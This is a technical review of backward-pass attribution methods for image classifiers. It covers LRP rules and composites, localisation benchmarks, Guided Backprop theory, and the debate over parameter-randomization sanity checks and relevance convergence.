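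For the main experiment they used a ResNet18 that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and maximised its class outputs. They compared ordinary ReLUs, ProxyGrad, and leaky ReLUs in both passes, all with the same trained weights. Every step had the same length, so a higher score had to come from better directions. The original ReLU network scored all the images. The approximate mean activations, with and without regularization (a slight blur and small rotations after each step), were:

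| Steps | Regularization | Ordinary ReLU | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | no | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | yes | 100 | 130 |

Leaky ReLUs in both passes tended to do worse than ordinary ReLUs at every slope. This is expected from a forward change, because the search was optimising the leaky network's function while the score came from a different one. The result doesn't show that the search failed on the leaky network itself.

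ProxyGrad's scores fell again at very high slopes, and with a slope of 0.3 the search for a "poncho" produced something like animal faces. Linse and colleagues speculate that a part of the network that processes faces dominated the search.

Training networks with ProxyGrad gave mixed results. On the object dataset Caltech101, ResNet18 reached a test accuracy of 62.9% with ProxyGrad, against 62.2% with leaky ReLUs in both passes and 56.0% with ordinary ReLUs. On a dataset of bird species, leaky ReLUs in both passes did best at 61.2%, while ProxyGrad reached at most 58.9%, about the same as ordinary ReLUs at 58.8%. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) applies the same idea to training with a wider choice of backward functions, including GELU and SiLU.

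Linse and colleagues tested optimisation by asking whether the modified gradient leads to a higher activation after many steps. They did not test attribution, which would mean dividing the output for an existing image among its pixels, and they measured neither localisation nor faithfulness. A gradient that misstates a pixel's local effect can help a search, as the one-pixel function shows, but in an attribution map it is an error unless there is some other reason to prefer it. The leaky derivative also doesn't conserve relevance. With a backward slope of 0.1 in the two-unit network, gradient × input gives $(5.7,-1.6)$, which sums to 4.1 although the output is 4, because the silent neuron passes back a gradient although it contributed nothing to the output.

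## How does the choice of backward rule affect localisation and faithfulness?

Researchers test whether a backward-only change improves an attribution map by keeping the trained network fixed and swapping the rule. In most of these experiments, using LRP-0 in every layer works poorly on deep image classifiers, and rules that favour positive contributions work better in the convolutional layers. The results differ on which rule works best in the layers near the output.

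### Why one rule for all layers does poorly

Early applications of LRP used the same rule in every layer, and *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the problems this causes. In a deep ReLU network, LRP-0 is as noisy as the gradient, a problem known as gradient shattering that is much milder in shallow networks. LRP-αβ avoids the noise, but its maps barely change when the target class changes. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, it marked much the same areas for "Bernese mountain dog" as for "tiger cat".

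A small example shows how the class gets lost. Suppose a network's convolutions have detected a cat feature with activation $c=3$ and a dog feature with activation $d=2$ in different parts of an image. Two dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons below, turn these into class scores:

$$p=\mathrm{ReLU}(c+d)=5,\qquad q=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d)=1$$

$$\text{cat}=p+3q=8,\qquad \text{dog}=p-3q=2$$

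The two rules divide these scores between the features $(c,d)$ as follows.

| Rule in the dense layers | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (12, −4) | (−6, 8) |
| z⁺ | (6, 2) | (1.2, 0.8) |

For the dog score, z⁺ assigns no relevance to $q$ because $q$ lowers the score. But $q$ is the only neuron that distinguishes the two animals. All the relevance therefore goes through $p$, which adds up the features, and the cat receives 60% of the relevance for "dog". LRP-0 gives the relevance the correct signs for both classes.

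### How a composite assigns rules by depth

A composite uses each rule where its weakness does the least harm. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the arrangement that most practitioners had adopted by 2019, starting from the output:

- **Dense layers** get LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a small ε. Evidence against a class has to keep its sign here, and there are usually too few of these layers for much noise to build up.
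- **Middle convolutions** get LRP-αβ, usually with α = 1 or 2. More recent composites often use LRP-γ. There are many of these layers, so a rule that lets large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel would amplify noise at each step.
- **Early convolutions** usually get the same rule as the middle ones. The alternative is the flat rule, which ignores activations and weights and divides a neuron's relevance evenly among its inputs.
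- **Pixels** get the flat rule or the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule. Pixel values differ from ReLU activations in that they can be negative after preprocessing, and a rule that multiplies by the pixel value gives a pixel with value zero no relevance at all. The flat rule gives the same result if a constant is added to every pixel value, and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule takes the range of possible values into account.

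The resolution of the map depends on how many layers use the flat rule. The map for "tiger cat" shows details such as the fur pattern when none of the convolutional layers use the rule, and a coarse blob over the cat when all of them do. The flat rule makes no sense in dense layers, because it would spread relevance over the whole image.

In the example, LRP-0 in the dense layers gives the dog feature 8 units of relevance for "dog" and the cat feature −6. If the convolutional layers use z⁺, each feature's relevance keeps its sign down to the pixels, so the positive relevance for "dog" ends up on the dog.

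### The first measurements of composites

Until 2019, researchers favoured composites because of how their heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to quantify the advantage, by measuring the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's bounding box. They also divided this share by the fraction of the image that the box covers, which gives small objects more influence on the average. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1 on this weighted measure.

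The experiments tested explanations of two trained networks. CaffeNet was tested on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, many of which show objects of several classes. VGG-16 was tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each with one labelled class. Guided Backprop, included for comparison, is a modified gradient that passes back only positive values through ReLUs that were active in the forward pass.

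| Rule | VOC, weighted | VOC, share | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 in all layers | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| LRP-αβ in all layers, α = 2 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| LRP-αβ in all layers, α = 1 | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
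| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

(The published table has two ImageNet rows with the label for uniform α = 2. The other one has a weighted score of 1.797 and a share of 0.693, and it is probably a mislabelled composite.)

Composites clearly perform best on VOC. On ImageNet, their advantage almost disappears in the unweighted share, where the best composite scores 0.714 and Guided Backprop 0.710. The composite with α = 1 does slightly worse than α = 1 in all layers. The gain on ImageNet comes mostly from small objects. When the box covers at most a quarter of the image, the best composite puts 40% of the relevance inside it, compared with 33% for α = 2 in all layers.

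Among the uniform rules, LRP-0 beats LRP-αβ on VOC but loses to it on ImageNet. This would make sense if LRP-αβ has trouble with several classes in one image and LRP-0 has trouble with depth, since VGG-16, the network used on ImageNet, is the deeper one. However, the network and the dataset changed together, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites better represent the model's reasoning, but they measured only localisation. To connect the two, they tested whether the networks mainly use the object by replacing either the inside or the outside of the bounding box with the average colour. The class score fell more when the object was missing, so it is reasonable to assume that the networks rely mainly on the object on average. But the test doesn't measure how much relevance the background should receive in a particular image,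 so it can't establish whether a share of 0.714 inside the box is more faithful than one of 0.690.

### Grids in which some cells cannot matter

One way to avoid this assumption is to control what the network can use. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and explained the score of one photograph's class. They mainly tested VGG19 and ResNet152, and used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

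In the grid pointing game, an existing test, the network processes a whole grid of four images. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls in the correct cell, so relevance spread evenly scores 25%. A high score is desirable only if the other cells contain no evidence for the class. They may contain some, for example when two cells show different breeds of dog and the network uses features of both.

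Rao and colleagues therefore designed DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutions separately and has its own classification head. The other three cells cannot affect the explained score, so any relevance assigned to them is an error. They also put a photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, to detect methods that highlight everything resembling the class. Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their averaged gradients, highlighted both photographs although only one could influence the score. A third version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but lets features near a border draw on neighbouring cells, and gave similar results.

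LRP and the gradient methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, since the gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is zero. DiFull is therefore good at exposing certain errors but is little help in choosing a backward rule. It also doesn't measure how relevance is distributed within the correct cell, so a map that covers that cell evenly would get a perfect score whichever parts of it the network used. For this reason, Rao and colleagues call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

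Scores in the grid pointing game did differ between rules. Rao and colleagues kept LRP-ε in the dense layers and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule at the pixels, and varied γ in the other convolutions. Values of γ up to 0.01 localised poorly, particularly at the pixels. Larger values, including the commonly used 0.25 and the limit of infinite γ (the z⁺ rule), localised well on both networks. At every depth, LRP with z⁺ in the convolutions outperformed all the other methods they tested.

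Their explanation makes this success less impressive. Gradient × input, which is close to LRP-ε, already localises well at the last convolutional layer. If the rules below that layer pass on only positive contributions, the sign of the relevance cannot change on the way down, so the correct cell stays mostly positive and the others don't become positive. In the cat-and-dog example, the signs of −6 and 8 are set before the relevance enters the convolutions. The pixel map therefore localises well largely because the last layer's map did, and it leaves out how negative contributions shaped the features in between. Rao and colleagues consider how to treat these contributions an open problem.

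Some of the benefit may also come from smoothing. Blurring gradient × input maps on VGG19 greatly improved localisation, and wider blurs improved it further. The unblurred maps must have contained the right location, but their positive and negative values alternated too finely to show it. Blurring gave no systematic improvement on ResNet networks or on VGG19 with batch normalization. The suggested explanation is that batch normalization, which centres activations around zero, makes the signs of individual contributions almost random and leaves the actual evidence in the biases.

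### Questions that determine where the evidence is

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduces a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes, where the location of the evidence is known. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" has a single target object, and the program that renders the scene supplies that object's exact mask. CLEVR-XAI has 39,761 questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones, which can involve several objects.

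The network was a Relation Network, in which four convolutional layers processed the image and four dense layers combined pairs of image locations with a representation of the question. Three more dense layers predicted the answer from the sum of the results. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues report two scores, mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The best version of LRP, which used LRP-αβ with α = 1 in all hidden layers and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule at the pixels, scored 0.85 and 0.72 on simple questions. Replacing the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule with α = 1 at the pixels lowered the scores to 0.80 and 0.69. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 and 0.53, and gradient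 × input scored 0.43 and 0.31.

The results agree with the box and grid experiments that favouring positive contributions helped in the convolutions. LRP-ε in all layers did very poorly. The rankings differ for the dense layers. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers, as a composite would, gave results equal to or slightly worse than α = 1 throughout, and using it in all seven dense layers was consistently worse.

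A likely reason is that the question partly makes the explanation specific to its target, as LRP-0 does in a classifier's dense layers. A classifier's convolutional activations are the same whichever class one explains, so only the backward pass can separate the evidence for the cat from the evidence for the dog. In the Relation Network, the question enters the forward pass and changes the hidden activations, so a positive-only rule that follows the strongest activations already follows the object the question asks about. Arras and colleagues also doubt that sensitivity to the class is a fair requirement for classifiers trained on images with one labelled object, because such networks learn to detect all the important features in an image before choosing a class.

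The masks are probably the best ground truth among these localisation tests, but they are imperfect. Colour can only be read from the object itself, and LRP's mass accuracy on colour questions was 0.87, close to the overall 0.85. For shape, the network might also use the object's shadow, which lies outside the mask. In total, 96% of the relevance fell on some object, so most of the misplaced relevance was on other objects. The scores also rose with the model's confidence, and LRP's mass accuracy was 0.90 on answers with a probability above 0.99999. Some relevance outside the mask may therefore reflect the network's uncertainty between objects rather than an error of the rule.

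The absolute numbers are biased upwards because Arras and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose the best variant of each method and the best way of combining the three colour channels into one map. For mass accuracy, the best-scoring ways of combining the channels squared the relevance values, which favours maps with a few strong peaks and removes the distinction between evidence for and against the answer. A mass accuracy of 0.85 is therefore not comparable with the shares that Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured.

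### Adaptive rules and faithfulness in 2026

The experiments above mainly tested where relevance falls. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) compared rules by localisation and by the effect of blurring parts of the image.

Gibaru and Nyiri begin with a theoretical result about references. A reference assigns a number to every connection, and these numbers set the proportions in which each neuron should divide its relevance. For any reference, exactly one relevance-conserving backward rule matches these proportions with zero relative entropy, a measure of how far two sets of proportions differ. That rule is LRP-0 if the reference is the ordinary contributions, and z⁺ if it is the positive contributions alone. Every rule achieves the minimum of zero for its own reference, so the theorem cannot be used to decide which rule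 is better. Gibaru and Nyiri state that it neither selects a reference nor guarantees faithfulness.

The framework does lead to some new rules. One fixes a problem with LRP-αβ, which creates or destroys relevance at neurons whose inputs all have the same sign. The new rule gives those inputs all of the neuron's relevance. Another, the adaptive αβ rule, also makes the weights depend on how active a neuron is. It divides the neuron's activation by the largest in its layer, then gives that fraction of the relevance to the supporting inputs and the rest to the opposing inputs. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$ at $(3,2)$, which outputs 4, the rule gives $(4,0)$ if the neuron is the most active in its layer, the same as z⁺. If the largest activation in the layer is 8, it gives $(2,2)$. The second input then gets positive relevance even though it lowers the output, which is hard to justify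 as an explanation of that neuron, whatever its effect on the whole map.

They also propose Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which starts from the positive contributions in all layers and rescales them together until relevance is conserved. For example, if an input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5, the z⁺ rule sends 4 units of relevance through the first neuron because it splits the output using only the last layer's contributions. The Sinkhorn version balances both layers and sends 10/3 units through that neuron.

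Gibaru and Nyiri measured faithfulness on VGG-16 using 200 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They blurred patches of 16 by 16 pixels, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and used the area between the two output curves as the score. They measured localisation as the share of absolute relevance that fell on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs. For another 50 Imagenette photographs, they computed the rank correlation between the relevance maps for the network's two highest-scoring classes.

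| Rule in all layers | Perturbation score | Relevance on the animal | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z⁺ | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| LRP-αβ (2, 1), repaired | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive αβ | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Random map | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

LRP-αβ localised better than the z⁺ rule, putting more relevance on the animal, but the two did not differ measurably in faithfulness on this test (paired difference 0.000 ± 0.003). The Sinkhorn rule did worse than both on each measure and took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for z⁺.

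The last column is a reason to be careful with the perturbation score. With z⁺, the maps for the two classes rank the pixels in almost the same order, yet the rule still shares the top score. These rules are uniform, so they have the same problem as in the cat-and-dog example. But if a photograph contains one main object, the test does not penalise a map that marks that object for every class. Gibaru and Nyiri note that the test rewards maps that cover the object. Detecting the missing class information would require images with several objects, or a score based on the difference between two classes.

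LRP-0 maps, by contrast, depend more on the class but barely beat random maps in the blurring test. About half of their relevance is negative and alternates with positive values from pixel to pixel, so the two largely cancel within a patch. In addition, 92% of the output goes to the biases instead of the pixels. A patch 16 pixels across may be too small to average out the noise, given that Rao and colleagues used blurs as wide as 257 pixels.

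The ranking changed on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network with GELU activations, layer normalization and skip connections. Its hidden activations can be negative, and z⁺ lost a median of 45% of the output across the images at points where both inputs to a skip connection's sum were negative. Gibaru and Nyiri therefore used a repaired positive-only rule, which assigns relevance to the negative inputs when none are positive. On the same 200 Imagenette photographs, the repaired rule scored 0.216 and the adaptive rule 0.249.

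LRP-0 also scored 0.216, so favouring positive contributions gave no advantage here. Gradient × input scored only 0.063. It differs from LRP-0 on this network because LRP-0 treats the GELU ratio and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants. Treating them as constants apparently mattered more than the choice between LRP-0 and the positive-only rule.

In another test, Gibaru and Nyiri kept only the 10% most relevant pixels and blurred everything else. Of the 173 photographs that ConvNeXt-Tiny had originally classified correctly, it still recognised 47% with the adaptive rule and 41% with the positive-only rule, a difference of about ten photographs. The adaptive rule may suit networks with activations of both signs, but it scored slightly below z⁺ on VGG-16, and two networks and ten classes are too few to recommend it generally.

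## Does a modified backward pass still explain the trained model?

Gibaru and Nyiri computed z⁺ maps on VGG-16 and found that the maps for a photograph's two highest-scoring classes ranked the pixels almost identically. Class scores differ only because of the last layer's weights, so these maps can contain very little information from that layer. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about how much this matters and whether it makes a map unfaithful.

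### The parameter randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test. If a map depends on what the network has learned, destroying the learned weights should change the map. The procedure is:

1. Compute the map for an image on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
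3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In a second version, they randomized a single layer and left the others trained. They measured similarity with the rank correlation between the pixels' scores and with SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images.

They applied the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps, and to smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The paper reports that Guided Backprop maps did not, even when the whole network was random, but this was partly wrong. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed a bug in the code, and an erratum on the paper's code page, *sanity checks saliency*, corrects the claim. Guided Backprop ignores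 the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers does distort its maps.

For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison includes signs. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values reflected this. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, which the test leaves unchanged, so the input's outline remains visible even if the gradient is noise.

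Brocki and Chung (2020) show in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* how strongly multiplying by the pixel values can shape a map. They pasted black squares into half of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier that detected the squares with 99.8% accuracy. Rectified Gradient, a relative of Guided Backprop that ends with this multiplication, gave the squares a score of exactly zero because black pixels have the value zero. Brocki and Chung suggest that the same multiplication explains why some modified maps seem to survive randomization. It can't explain the result for Guided Backprop, which doesn't multiply by the pixel values.

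### Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution

Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution change only the backward pass of the ReLU. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is $z$ and the gradient arriving from above is $\delta$. The ordinary gradient passes $\delta$ on if $z$ is positive. Deconvolution ignores $z$ and passes $\delta$ on if $\delta$ is positive. Guided Backpropagation passes $\delta$ on only if both are positive.

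| Method | z = 2, δ = 3 | z = 2, δ = −3 | z = −2, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided Backprop | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding negative gradients can remove class information from the explanation. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the dog score is $p-3q$, with $p=\mathrm{ReLU}(c+d)$ and $q=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d)$. Its gradient with respect to the cat and dog features $(c,d)$ is $(-2,4)$, which correctly favours the dog. Guided Backprop discards the $-3$ at $q$ and returns $(1,1)$, which favours neither animal.

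Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that what remains is largely a copy of the image. They begin with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. For an image patch $y$, Guided Backprop computes a sum over the filters $w_i$, where $v_i$ is the weight that connects filter $i$ to the class score:

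$$\sum_i \max(0,v_i)\,w_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i^\top y>0]$$

The last factor is 1 for filters that respond to the patch and 0 for the rest. The filters that respond all point within 90 degrees of $y$. If there are many of them, their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel, and their average points in the direction of $y$. Because Guided Backprop has also removed the negative $v_i$, these contributions add up to a picture of the patch. The class affects the result only through $v_i$, and with many random filters the positive parts of $v_i$ have the same average for every class, so the picture is the same for every class.

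The other two methods each lack one of these ingredients. The gradient keeps the negative $v_i$, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Deconvolution includes filters that did not respond, and their average is also noise. Adding a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest activation in each small window, fixes deconvolution because the layer mostly selects filters that did respond. Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a random network with 256 filters, where adding max-pooling turned the deconvolution map from noise into a recognisable image of a cat.

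The copy is good only if the network has enough filters for their size. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, the theory requires at most on the order of a thousand to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where each neuron receives the whole image, even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 filters in the convolutional network.

The theory is less complete for trained networks. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the copy. Nie and colleagues try to explain why the class still has no influence by pointing out that two neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer have very similar histograms of incoming weights. They conclude that the neurons' modified gradients are nearly the same. This doesn't strictly follow, since two neurons can have the same histogram but have their large weights on different inputs.

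The experiments on the trained network are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more than Guided Backprop or deconvolution maps. When a tiny perturbation made VGG-16 classify a panda as a busby (a fur hat), the gradient map changed a lot and the other two barely changed. Replacing the trained weights of the dense layers with random ones also left the Guided Backprop map almost unchanged.

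### How the z⁺ rule loses the later layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the criticism to LRP. Their argument starts by writing the z⁺ rule as a matrix. If $r_{l+1}$ lists the relevance of the neurons in one layer, the relevance in the layer below is

$$r_l=Z_l^+\,r_{l+1},$$

where each column of $Z_l^+$ contains the fractions in which one neuron divides its relevance. These fractions are never negative, and in each column they add up to 1. In the cat-and-dog example, $p$ gives 60% to the cat feature and 40% to the dog feature, while $q$ gives everything to the cat feature:

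$$Z^+=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&1\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the output layer also uses z⁺, the relevance reaching $p$ and $q$ has the same sign. The cat feature therefore receives between 60% and 100% of the total for every class, whatever the output layer's weights are, so even the class "dog" has at most 40% of its relevance on the dog.

Each further layer narrows the range. Take three layers whose matrices are, from the top down,

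$$Z_3=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\quad Z_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2\\0.5&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad Z_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose one class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and another with all its relevance on the second. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. The relevance vectors of the two classes develop as follows.

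| Position | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Below layer 3 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.724 |
| Below layer 2 | (0.41, 0.59) | (0.29, 0.71) | 0.976 |
| Below layer 1 | (0.564, 0.436) | (0.516, 0.484) | 0.995 |

The two final vectors are the columns of the product

$$Z_1Z_2Z_3=\begin{pmatrix}0.564&0.516\\0.436&0.484\end{pmatrix}.$$

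With more layers, the columns would become practically equal. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, and it turns every starting vector into a multiple of that vector. The layers above can then change only the map's overall size and sign. People normally rescale maps before viewing them, so the size has no visible effect.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. A real network has a finite number of layers, so how fast the product converges matters more than its limit. They simulated the product using random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns were parallel up to rounding error.

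The condition about right angles matters for convolutions. In a convolution with 1 by 1 filters, neurons at different places in the image share no inputs, and their columns are at right angles. Relevance never moves between places, so the columns converge only within each place. Larger filters overlap, which gradually mixes the places. Later layers can therefore still affect how much relevance a region gets after they have stopped affecting the details within it.

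LRP-0 avoids the convergence because its matrices can have negative entries. Suppose the next layer down has two neurons, one with contributions of 3 and −2 and the other with −2 and 3. LRP-0 turns the last two vectors in the table into $(0.82,0.18)$ and $(0.58,0.42)$, which makes the difference between the classes five times as large. It also amplifies any noise in that direction by the same factor, so LRP-0's ability to preserve the class is related to its noisiness in deep networks.

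### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues introduced a metric called cosine similarity convergence to test whether this happens in trained networks. They replace the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagate both down with the rule under test, and record their cosine similarity at each layer. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for the small images of CIFAR-10, using 200 images and five random vectors per image. The metric uses the trained weights, so it doesn't require a randomized network.

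| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| z⁺, including deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop | Converges, among the fastest |
| LRP-αβ with (2, 1) | Converges |
| LRP-αβ with (5, 4) | Converges less on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the signal in each neuron's input | Both converge, PatternAttribution more slowly |
| Guided Backprop, deconvolution, Rectified Gradient | Converge |
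| LRP-0 | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

Apart from LRP-αβ with (5, 4) on VGG-16, the converging methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. For z⁺, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. LRP-αβ with (2, 1) also has negative entries, so having some is not enough to prevent convergence. The (5, 4) setting has more negative relevance and keeps more information, but its maps are noisy.

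Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In the parameter randomization test, the converging methods produced similar maps even after some convolutional layers had been randomized. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map for z⁺, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and used the higher similarity.

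DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, was the only modified method that did not converge. It explains how the output differs from its value at a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image, and tracks positive and negative relevance separately. In a linear layer the two mix, because negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. To test whether this mixing prevented convergence, Sixt and colleagues removed it by using only positive weights for positive relevance and only negative weights for negative relevance. This version of DeepLIFT converged, which is good evidence that the mixing was the reason, because only one step of the method had changed.

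The matrix theorem doesn't cover every method in the table. Guided Backprop and deconvolution discard negative values at each layer, which no fixed matrix can do. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues for these two methods. For PatternAttribution, they have no proof, only measurements on a single set of estimated patterns.

### Composites keep some of the class information

The composites that Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested use LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutions. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the relevance vectors did not converge in the dense layers but began to converge in the convolutions. Randomizing the weights changed the composites' maps mainly by making regions stronger or weaker, while the fine structure within those regions stayed the same.

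This fits what Rao and colleagues observed on grids of photographs, where the signs set near the output persisted down to the pixels. A composite can therefore show which animal counts as evidence for "dog", but the details it highlights on the dog, such as an ear or the fur, are mostly the ones it would highlight for any class.

Composites did worse on ResNet-50. This network has only one dense layer, which follows an averaging step that gives every location in the last convolutional layer the same gradient. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 locations, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to combine information from the whole image. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite still converged across the whole map.

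Subtracting one class's map from another's makes the difference between them visible but does not prevent the convergence. Contrastive LRP, for example, subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. If the two maps are nearly identical, the result depends on the small difference between them.

### The reply from developers of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomization test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them, including Binder, Montavon and Samek, had developed LRP. The team compared the randomization test with an occlusion test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, with a blurred copy and measured how much the class probability fell.

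The two tests gave nearly opposite rankings. In the occlusion test, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but those three did better in the randomization test. Binder and colleagues offer two main explanations.

**Noise gets a good score.** SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

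where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two corresponding patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. They prove that, among maps with non-negative covariance and given means, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that drew a new random map each time would therefore pass perfectly. The same is true of rank correlation. They also tried the mean squared difference between rescaled maps, which is about 2 for unrelated maps with means near zero, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. This could mean that these methods respond strongly to the weights or that their maps are mostly noise, and the test can't tell which.

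**Randomizing the top layers leaves the trained lower layers unchanged.** If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give it no relevance before or after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above layer 12 with five random seeds and applied an LRP composite. In the resulting maps, hats, fish outlines and a golf flagstick stood out before and after randomization, while lake surfaces and grass stayed blank. Maps of the total activation at layer 12 showed similar patterns.

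Their second theorem extends this to pixels that the lower layers do respond to. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

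For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this probability is about 3%. It rises to 9% if there are nine times as many small activations. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them to be low, partly because many activations are exactly zero (at least 30% in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121). Regions with strong activations therefore usually dominate the output even after the layers above them are randomised.

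Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also stayed nearly the same, because most of the relevance bypassed the randomized layer through the skip connection. A completely different map would have been wrong, because the output had not changed completely.

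These arguments justify some similarity, but not almost identical maps. The theorem for strong activations covers only the size of their contribution. Random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so a faithful signed map should often change a region from evidence for the class to evidence against it. Binder and colleagues consider the test especially misleading when it uses absolute values. The theorem also covers only one neuron, and they rely on the VGG-16 maps to extend it to whole networks. Those maps came from a composite with LRP-0 in the dense layers, so they are weak support for using z⁺ throughout.

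### Whether a failed test shows unfaithfulness

Binder and colleagues accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the test as such a check on maps from a new image classifier, and reports that randomizing the weights changed the maps greatly. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the test's results depend on how one randomizes the weights, which is another reason not to read much into small differences in those results.

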